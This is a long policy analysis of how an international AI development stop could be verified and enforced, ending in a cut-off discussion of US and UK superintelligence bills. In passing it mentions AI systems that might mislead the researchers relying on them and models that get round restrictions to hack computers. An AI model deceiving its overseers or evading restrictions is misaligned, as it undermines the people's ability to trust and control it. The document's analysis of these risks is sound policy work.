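American export controls give some idea of how large the losses can be. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the estimate assumes that only about a quarter of all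 diversion comes to light. Most of the smuggled chips are presumably scattered among many buyers, but a tenth of them gathered in one place could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six weeks.

The largest prosecution shows how an inspection can go wrong. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and the defendants arranged to send huge numbers of them on to China. Prosecutors say they filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's auditors, then relabelled some of them for Commerce Department inspectors. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), one defendant, a contractor linked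 to the server maker Super Micro, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. The charges against the other two remain unproven. Treaty inspectors would have to switch machines on and test them, because counting boxes and checking serial numbers is not enough.

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found two smaller routes in public records. Chinese universities bought restricted chips bundled into larger contracts, and traders shipped them through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS also examined the opaque ownership of a Singaporean company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. Its chip count is almost certainly too low, since it included only chips identified by name in the records.

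Governments could catch more by comparing their records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Treaty members could ask each other about such a gap and inspect the sites involved.

The smuggling record probably makes tracking under a treaty look harder than it would be. China opposes the American controls, and selling the restricted chips inside China is legal. Under a treaty, Chinese police would be expected to pursue the same smugglers. But the record also shows that a large supply network already exists, which the Chinese government could use if it wanted to cheat. Some of the demand may now move to legal sales, which at least leave records that inspectors could use later. Since January 2026 American officials have been able to license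 sales case by case for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips.

Chips could also report where they are. In one method, a trusted computer sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. The method fails if someone can copy the chip's secret key into another device, and a missing reply may only mean the chip is switched off. Dorsey (2026) says in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated such location checks on H100s.

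People disagree about whether the checks would work across millions of chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in a US bill, the Chip Security Act, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks are unreliable at scale and warns that the added mechanism could give hackers a way in.

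Even if Congress passes the bill, it will provide much less than a treaty would need. It covers chips sent abroad, so it would give China no information about chips in Texas. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Commerce Department could choose "periodic" audits instead of location checks, and that owners could move hardware before an audit they knew was coming. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, the bill explicitly does not require kill switches or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside an approved area. Officials might therefore learn that a smuggled chip had moved, but the chip would keep working.

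### What are the chips doing?

Once inspectors know where a chip is, they need to know whether it is running a permitted model or training a forbidden one. Frontier training links thousands of chips and moves large amounts of data between them, whereas chips that answer users' questions can work in small groups that exchange little data with each other. Inspectors could therefore restrict the connections between groups, which would severely slow large training runs without affecting most ordinary use.

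Inspectors could also install sealed cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rely on security features inside the chips. They could also make owners keep a record of every job the chips run. Inspectors would then repeat a random sample of those jobs on machines they trust and check that the results match.

Few of these tools are ready for use against a hostile government. Scher says verifying how chips are used still needs considerable research. A state with physical control of its chips could tamper with them or make them appear to be doing other work. Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless think inspectors could prevent violations at known sites by having any doubtful chips switched off and confirming that they stay off. MIRI's draft also relies on this fallback. It is technically sound, but every data centre that inspectors could not verify would have to stop serving its users.

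*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that governments do not need to wait for better technology. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question employees, examine hardware, and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, but could not change anything. Most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, according to the commentary, so much of the evidence already exists. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether AI systems were doing research on their own successors.

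Inspection would probably work well at a company that had agreed to it. An engineer might mislabel one experiment, but a training run that occupied thousands of chips for weeks would be hard to hide from inspectors who could read the job records and talk to the staff. Inspectors could also enforce more detailed rules than any device in a chip could, such as a limit on certain kinds of post-training.

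Inspectors would learn the company's secrets. AI Frontiers argues that rival states can already steal these through hacking and bribery. That may be true of many individual secrets, but an inspector would learn a laboratory's entire working method rather than the fragments a spy gets. The country in the lead would give up more than its rival, and the spread of this knowledge could help someone build a dangerous system if the agreement failed. Anthropic's cuts to METR's published assessment suggest that companies would accept this kind of inspection only if a law compelled them.

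Whole-lab inspection also can't find an undeclared second laboratory. To find one, AI Frontiers would rely on production records, satellite images and electricity data, and it considers hidden projects hard to sustain. This is the least convincing part of the proposal, given the smuggling estimates and the limits of satellite detection.

### Could inspectors detect forbidden research?

A ban on research is harder to check than a ban on large training runs, because researchers may need very little hardware to develop a good idea. Scher cites an analysis of the advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those advances with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size.

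Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster to test them. Inspectors could make owners of large clusters submit their training code, then check it for methods that nobody had used before the ban. A secret team might still develop a new method, but it couldn't use it on an inspected cluster without attracting attention.

Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a research ban. Eight deal with covert projects, twelve with organisations that have declared themselves, and five with the use of declared chips. The last three aim to keep dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading. They differ greatly in how soon governments could use them:

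- Whistleblower schemes, interviews, intelligence gathering and signed statements from employees could begin almost immediately.
- AI tools that review code are already common, but inspectors would have to prove that the tool saw all the code and that nobody had fooled it.
- Monitoring what people ask AI models to do would extend the filters companies already use. Proving to a foreign inspector that the filters cover every relevant chip would be much harder.
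- Systems that let chips run only approved models need more work. The closest precedent, copy protection for films and software, has a poor record.

Scher favours automated code review for companies that have declared themselves, because it could report a violation without showing the rest of the code to a human inspector. He also includes some weak methods, such as polygraphs, which scientists have not shown to be reliable.

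The number of people to watch would be manageable, perhaps tens of thousands. Scher expects that criminalizing the research would deter most of them and scare off investors, cutting the total research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls this estimate speculative. If it is right, a ban would greatly slow progress but not end it.

His estimates are most useful if people still do the research. A capable model can be copied, so a secret project with enough chips could run thousands of copies as researchers without recruiting anyone who might inform on it. For this reason, Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem. Governments could monitor AI systems more intrusively than human scientists, with fewer moral objections, but only if they had found the machines running those systems.

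A government could abuse some of these powers by using search warrants, monitoring software and reviews before publication against dissidents or legitimate scientists. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve searches. This would guard against abuse, but the host government could also delay the appointment by withholding its consent.

### How much warning would a violation give?

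A party's breakout time is how long it would need to build a forbidden system after abandoning an agreement. Negotiators designed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran around the same idea. Before the deal, by American estimates, Iran could have made enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb in two or three months. The deal cut Iran's stock of enriched uranium and its number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich it, so that this would take at least a year. Inspectors could not physically prevent Iran from breaking out, but other governments would have had time to notice and respond. After the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran expanded its programme and the breakout time shrank to weeks.

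In an AI agreement, chips would correspond to the centrifuges and the best permitted model to the uranium stock. Limiting either would lengthen the breakout time. The comparison is not exact, because a strong AI model can help build its successor, while uranium cannot help engineers design better centrifuges. More capable permitted models would leave a violator with less work to do and help it do that work faster. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, so negotiators would want a wide margin of error.

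A country with a million H100-equivalents in inspected data centres could expel the inspectors and, on the assumptions used above, complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month, perhaps after preparing the code and data in secret. Under MIRI's draft, the complaint procedure alone could take nearly a week of that month. Sanctions seldom change a government's mind in three weeks, so other countries would soon have to choose between sabotage, force and letting the run finish.

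If the world had removed its chips and chip factories, Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding them would take a decade or more, which would leave plenty of time for sanctions and negotiation after a country openly withdrew. A secret stock of chips would shorten that time considerably. A country that had hidden 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than ten months, although 10²⁷ would take eight years. Dismantling therefore protects much better against open withdrawal than against concealment, and Krueger's expectation of years of warning depends on a thorough search at the start. A hidden stock would at least become harder to maintain as its chips failed, because nobody would be making new ones.

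### What if a state refuses to comply?

The mildest effective measure against most countries would be to stop selling them chips, since few could make their own. Governments could also impose sanctions, or offer security guarantees and access to permitted AI services in return for cooperation.

Such pressure would be much weaker against the United States or China, which already have large stocks of chips. AI Frontiers suggests that if either refused inspection, the other could slow it by restricting exports, sabotaging important suppliers or attacking its systems. Hackers might corrupt training data or damage chips, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges. But sabotage delays a country without making it comply, and either country could use it. The same commentary warns that an unrestrained race could lead to retaliatory sabotage and then wider conflict.

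Military force would be technically effective against large data centres, which can't move, are easy to see, and depend on power lines and cooling plants. But an American president who ordered a strike on data centres in China would be risking nuclear war to prevent a disaster that many experts consider unlikely. Chinese leaders would know this and might not believe a threat to strike. MIRI's draft requires countries to promise in peacetime not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but a country might not keep that promise if it were actually attacked.

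A government could also attack the wrong site by mistake. A steady electrical load and a row of chillers could belong to a secret laboratory or to a cryptocurrency mine. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons stocks that did not exist, and evidence about a hidden computing cluster could easily be more ambiguous than the evidence was then. Force would do least against the violators who are hardest to detect, because a government cannot bomb a cluster it has not found. A cluster of 1,000 chips might be in an office building in the middle of a city.

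Even so, a treaty would not necessarily make war more likely than an uncontrolled race would. Without a treaty, a government might still attack if it feared its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, and it would be acting on less information. A treaty would give both sides inspectors, hotlines and time to explain a suspicious event, but it would also define violations that a government might feel obliged to punish. Scher and colleagues admit that no enforcement system is certain to hold. Leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

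### Would licensing be easier to enforce?

An international licensing system that aimed for the same assurance would require all of these tasks except most of the policing of research. Whether each task would be harder than under a stop depends on what the licence allows.

Hidden chips might matter slightly less under licensing than under a stop. If everyone could legally train large models under supervision, a secret cluster of 1,000 chips would be unlikely to produce a model more advanced than the best licensed ones. Inspectors could concentrate on larger sites, which satellites can see. New chips would be harder to track, because companies would keep buying them in growing numbers, whereas MIRI's council could cap production.

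A stop and a licensing system differ most in what inspectors would have to check about how chips are being used. Under a stop, inspectors at a known data centre mainly need to establish that no large training run is taking place. Under licensing, they would see many large runs and have to decide whether each one used the approved code and data, whether the promised safeguards were in place, and whether the model was later improved without authorisation. Scher notes that software may be able to tell training from ordinary use, but that most realistic rules would be harder to enforce this way. Inspecting whole labs would help, but it would expose methods that companies were still competing to improve. Krueger's claim that stopping is easier holds for this task even if the chips remain.

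It does not hold for research. A licensing system could leave scientists free to develop and publish new algorithms, so regulators would not need to monitor tens of thousands of people or search for experiments that fit on eight chips. Under a rule like Amodei's proposed waiting period, however, inspectors would have to watch how companies used their newest models. A stop that keeps the chips but bans research is easier to supervise than licensing in data centres, but harder everywhere else.

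Licensing also changes the response to a violation. A company with a valuable licence has a strong reason to obey, and its own government can fine it, suspend the licence or take it to court. Most breaches would never become an international crisis. A breach by a government would be harder to deal with, because that government would already have running data centres, trained staff and models more advanced than a stop would have allowed. Its rivals would get less warning than under a stop, and they might spend much of the time they had arguing about whether an unlicensed run was dangerous at all.

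## How long would a stop hold as AI methods improve?

A treaty with a fixed limit on training compute would permit stronger models every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in about 4.2 years. MIRI's draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires no approval below 10²². By early 2031, a developer could therefore train a model equal to one just over the limit today without approval, and 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves uninspected, could do it in about 18 days.

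By the same arithmetic, a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would match today's runs of 10²⁶ FLOP after 4.2 years and today's runs of 10²⁷ FLOP after 6.3 years. The frontier may now be at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives a guess of about that much for the model's training compute.

Governments could keep lowering the limit, but would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters. A limit of 16 H100s would shrink to a single chip in two and a half years, and eventually inspectors would have to look for home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

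Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about as much as two years of average progress. Inspectors could plan for a steady threefold fall each year, but another invention of that size might come with almost no warning.

### How fast does a compute limit weaken?

The threefold rate is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues estimate the yearly gain from better algorithms at two to six times. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold gains. He guesses that companies calculate such figures from how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model.

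A rate measured that way may exaggerate how fast a fixed limit would weaken, because many new methods work best in very large training runs. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new design saves only 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A developer kept under a limit would miss most of the gain that a company with growing runs gets. Davidson expects the exaggeration to be modest when companies compare models a few months apart. It could be larger for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, since the leading laboratories now choose methods for runs hundreds of times that size.

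In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested small training runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They combined publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

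| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2 years | Rumours that Davidson mentions |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | Top of Bengio and colleagues' range |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | Historical estimate in MIRI's paper |
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | Bottom of Bengio and colleagues' range |
| 1.9-fold | 7.3 years | Patel and Han's small public models |

Even the slowest of these rates would undo the limit within a decade. Patel and Han's result is probably too low for a treaty's purposes, because they used only published methods and the companies also have unpublished ones.

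### Did progress speed up in 2026?

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures that suggest it did (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). The figures are for pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots them for 13 OpenAI models, tested on code from the company's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast.

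A compute limit would not necessarily weaken seven times as fast now, because loss also falls when a company spends more compute, and only better methods weaken the limit. The forum user gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), thinks OpenAI was only catching up after failing to scale up pre-training for two years, by applying two years of ordinary research at once and using computing power it already had. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indices of what models can do show no matching break in trend.

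Loss also doesn't reflect changes made to a model after pre-training. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. MIRI's draft caps such upgrades at 10²³ FLOP, but Scher and colleagues worry that someone will find a way to get far more capability out of a small upgrade.

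The price of using AI is falling faster still. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025 o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question, and within 18 months another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Estimates vary with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found yearly falls ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold.

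These are prices for running a finished model, so they cannot be substituted for the threefold fall in training compute. A cheap model may perform well because a much larger one generated its training data, and a stop would forbid anyone to train the larger one. Much of the fall in price might therefore end with the stop. Any further fall would still matter, because a hidden cluster that could run 100 copies of a model this year might run several hundred next year, and its operators could use them for forbidden research.

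### What would a ban on research achieve?

If AI methods keep improving, governments must either lower the limit until it covers ordinary computers or stop the improvement. Scher and colleagues favor stopping the improvement.

Aaron Scher speculatively estimated that a research ban would leave between 1% and 10% of the earlier research effort. If 10% remained and progress slowed in proportion, the compute needed would fall by about 10% a year instead of by a factor of three. It would then take 42 years to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, instead of four. If half the effort remained, it would take eight. A research ban would therefore have to be very effective for a treaty to hold for decades.

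Progress would probably slow by less than that, because the researchers who broke the law might be unusually able and would start with the most promising ideas. One discovery as big as the transformer would cut the 42 years by 18. Scher and colleagues also fear that someone will find an entirely different approach to AI that needs far less compute, and then limits on chips would do little.

If most of the gain in small models comes from data, as Patel and Han's experiment suggests, a ban on new network designs and training algorithms would not be enough. Officials would also have to police the collecting and filtering of text, which search engines and many other businesses do for ordinary reasons. Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less in large models, but the models people could train secretly under a treaty would be fairly small.

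AI systems could do some of this research themselves. Patel and Han relay AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in data look like ones an automated researcher could find by training models on different datasets and comparing the results. In that case, a ban that deterred nearly every human expert would achieve much less than Scher's estimate implies.

### Has the window narrowed since 2025?

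In November 2025, Scher and colleagues judged their agreement technically sufficient on the condition that governments stopped before anyone had trained an AI that could automate AI research. Once such a system exists, they wrote, governments have to control inference as well as training, which would require "more invasive measures".

A year later, AI can do a good deal of that research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models METR tested succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. They usually match or beat skilled humans on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, but do much worse when the work calls for judgment. METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom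 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR also assessed AI progress inside Anthropic in October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further speedup.

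The cause is disputed. A blogger's running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), observes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the reason. Training models to reason probably caused that speed-up, and Anthropic may just have had the same one a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lends this some support, since progress on three of the four measures it examined sped up when reasoning models arrived.

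For a treaty, the models' abilities matter more than the dispute about speed. A model that writes and runs experiments well but chooses them badly is still very useful to a small secret team that knows what it wants to try. A treaty signed today would therefore need to require either monitoring what people ask the strongest models to do or withdrawing those models, both of which Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

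Governments could not withdraw open-weight models that had already been released, so the amount of AI capability left outside their control when a stop began would depend on how far those models trailed the best closed ones. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best public closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

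Other estimates are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about four months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag for hacking. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models, which would make the true gap wider.

In Raschka's comparison, Kimi scores level with Claude Fable 5.1, which reached that score at the start of September. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. People may therefore already be able to download a model about as capable as the July models. This is only a suspicion, because a general benchmark score is a poor guide to research ability and Anthropic may have had stronger models in-house. But each month without a stop adds to the number of downloadable models, which a treaty cannot recall.

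Hardware limits what people can do with open-weight models for a while, because the largest ones need expensive servers, which inspectors might find. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If that pattern continues, abilities that were new in the autumn of 2026 will be available on home computers by the autumn of 2027. A stop before then would help, because it would forbid most of the training that produces those smaller models.

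A stop could still achieve something, though the opportunity has narrowed. The models that most worry Scher and colleagues do not exist yet, and training frontier models still takes data centres that are hard to hide. But a treaty would now have to cover existing models as well as limit training.

### Would a pause end in a sudden jump?

Critics of a pause warn that it would create an overhang. While training was stopped, factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep having ideas, and developers would use all of them at once when the pause ended. AI would then advance in one sudden leap instead of several smaller steps that people could have learned from.

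After a two-year pause, the first large training run could use roughly 60 times the effective compute of the last one before it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If chip stocks kept growing at that rate during the pause, they would be 6.8 times as large at the end, and if methods improved threefold a year, each chip would be nine times as effective. Without a pause, training runs growing fivefold a year and methods improving threefold would multiply effective compute by 15 each year. The 60-fold leap would therefore equal about a year and a half of ordinary progress. Developers would still be behind where they would have been without the pause, because two years of ordinary progress would have brought a 225-fold increase.

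A pause followed by a leap is worse than steady progress only if people would have learned something they needed from the intermediate models. That is quite possible, since regulators and safety researchers learn a lot from each generation and would meet the new models without having seen the ones in between. But they would also have had two more years to prepare. Whether the extra time makes up for the missed lessons depends on how much safety research can achieve with existing models.

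The objection is strongest against the mildest proposals, such as a six-month pause or a limit on training alone, because they would let chips and ideas accumulate. Lorica notes that Anthropic has made this point about limits on pre-training, since laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. The objection is much weaker against MIRI's draft, which restricts research and lets the council cap chip production. It barely applies to Krueger's plan, because there would be no chips to accumulate.

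Governments could also avoid the leap by raising the limit in steps, as Plan A would. But they would have to maintain the agreement while relaxing it, and the companies with the most idle chips would press them to go faster.

If gw is right, OpenAI's pre-training stalled for two years and then made very fast gains over several months, which would be a small example of an overhang. Yet the broad capability indices stayed on trend, so the delayed progress did not produce an obvious leap in what models could do. This is weak evidence about a full stop, which would also have prevented the other improvements OpenAI kept making to its models throughout.

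### How long must a stop last, and what would end it?

Nobody knows how long researchers will need to make superintelligence safe. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They would prepare for a halt lasting decades, because leaders can always end it early.

AI companies hope that AI systems can do the safety research, in which case a brief pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues call this approach an irresponsible gamble. The first systems able to help may not be able to solve the hardest problems, and more capable ones would be dangerous to build before anyone had solved those problems. People would also have to trust the work of systems that might be trying to mislead them.

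A long stop needs a research ban that nearly eliminates progress, as the 42-year example shows, and that means suppressing new ideas for a generation. Plan A leaves research open, so it has to finish much sooner, by about 2040. It therefore depends on solving alignment by then, which nobody can guarantee.

Some campaigners want to stop AI development first and settle the terms for resuming later, because people who want different futures may still agree on avoiding a catastrophe. Leaving the terms for later makes a treaty easier to sign, but it also means governments would negotiate them when some were impatient to resume. Under MIRI's draft, both the United States and China would have a veto.

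Pachocki has suggested a more precise kind of condition, described in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Such a limit would not cover reinforcement learning, so companies would have a reason to put more effort there. Loss is also hard to compare between companies that train on different data.

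The scheme is voluntary and would bind each company separately, but governments could write something similar into a treaty. It has an advantage over waiting for scientists to reach a consensus on superintelligence, because each step would be small and researchers could test their methods on slightly stronger models before anyone went further. They cannot test a method on superintelligence without building it, so any stop that ends safely will probably have to end in similar stages.

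Milestones for resuming development are hard to define. Developers can measure a model's loss to several decimal places, but there is no agreed measure of how well people understand the model or can monitor it, and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Until such a measure exists, the decision to resume would be a political judgment about disputed evidence. None of the proposals so far includes a fully credible way to end a stop. Steps tied to milestones come closest, provided that someone other than the developers decides when a milestone has been reached and the limit stays where it is if those deciding disagree.

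## Can one country stop AI by its own law?

A legislature can ban AI development at home without waiting for other countries to sign a treaty. In September 2026 members of the US Congress and the British Parliament introduced bills that would do so and send offenders to prison. Neither bill is likely to become law as it stands, but both show how hard it is to write a workable legal definition of a system that does not exist yet.

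### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, published their bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI.

The bill defines superintelligence more narrowly than the sponsors' summary of 3 September did. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system now qualifies if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, not just matches it, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

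The pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more, which 10,000 H100s could supply in about a month. That is ten times MIRI's limit, so a company could still train a model with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 took. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Licensing would then replace the pause, and a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

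The condition for ending the pause is odd because it depends on hiring and rule-making rather than on evidence about safety. A president who wanted to help the industry could end the pause early by filling the posts quickly and approving lenient rules. The pause would last longer if a president ignored the new department and left it short of staff, and Congress could also prolong it by withholding money.

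Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face "the corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that the bill's supporters include some people who would have to work under its rules, such as a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

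### Does the American bill ban today's AI?

The bill would also bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen examines this provision in the libertarian magazine Reason. The first of the six traits listed in the bill is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

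Schlangen points out that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". The sponsors also say there that the models can get round restrictions to hack into computers, another listed trait. So by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw AI that laboratories have already built. A prosecutor could also cite METR's estimate that AI probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

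This provision conflicts with the rest of the bill. The pause is temporary and companies can apply for a charter afterwards, but the ban on precursor traits appears to be permanent. A model that greatly speeds up AI research would stay illegal even after the department had written its rules. The sponsors may expect developers to remove such abilities, since under their summary the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. That would be difficult, because writing ordinary software takes much the same skills as writing code for an AI experiment. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and it would indeed exempt weaker and specialised ones. Read literally, however, it would permanently ban the most capable general-purpose models, including some now on sale.

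The word "possess" could extend the ban to users. A company that downloaded a strong open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro might possess a banned system. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so the company could face them if it kept using the model after officials warned it.

### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. ControlAI had written a draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, in May. The definition that Pinsent Masons quotes from the bill as introduced is almost identical to the one in the draft. Both versions also provide for monitoring precursors, create criminal offences and require the government to seek a treaty. The finer details below come from the May draft.

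The draft defines superintelligence by what it could do to the British state, so a court would not have to compare a machine with a human mind. A system qualifies if it can seriously damage national security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The requirement of serious damage to national security keeps the definition from covering ordinary software. Without it, "circumvent" would cover any program that helps criminals hide their messages from the police.

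Anyone who intentionally or recklessly tried to develop such a system could go to prison for life. The draft defines recklessness more broadly than English criminal law, which normally treats people as reckless only if they knew of the risk they were taking. Under the draft, a developer who never considered the risk could be guilty if a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have acted differently.

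The court would also presume a substantial risk if the developer's work had materially improved a "precursor skill". The draft names four:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into harmful acts
- acquiring money or credit
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons

In each case the system would have to be able to do this with little or no human direction. Suppose a London company trained a better programming assistant and found that it could also break into networks by itself. The court would presume that the company's work carried a substantial risk of helping create superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company had ignored the risk or unreasonably gone ahead despite it. The British bill is therefore less likely than the American one to criminalise a model just because it has a certain ability, but an ordinary upgrade could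 still expose its makers to prosecution.

Automating AI research would also be an offence, again with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The offence covers work meant to let AI systems do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has such autonomy if it shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each important stage. Developers might avoid the offence by having an employee approve every stage, even with little scrutiny. The draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement for precursor skills, but it has no such wording for automated research.

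Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and a convicted developer would have to hand over the model to be destroyed. Officials could also order a company to stop an activity for up to six months, and renew the order, even if the company had broken no rule. That power might matter more than the threat of prison, because a minister could use it as soon as a model looked dangerous.

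The draft still needed work. For example, it sets a fine for an offence under section 13(7), but that subsection only requires the Home Secretary to review an assessment. The offence of ignoring the required precautions is in section 13(9).

### What has happened to the two bills?

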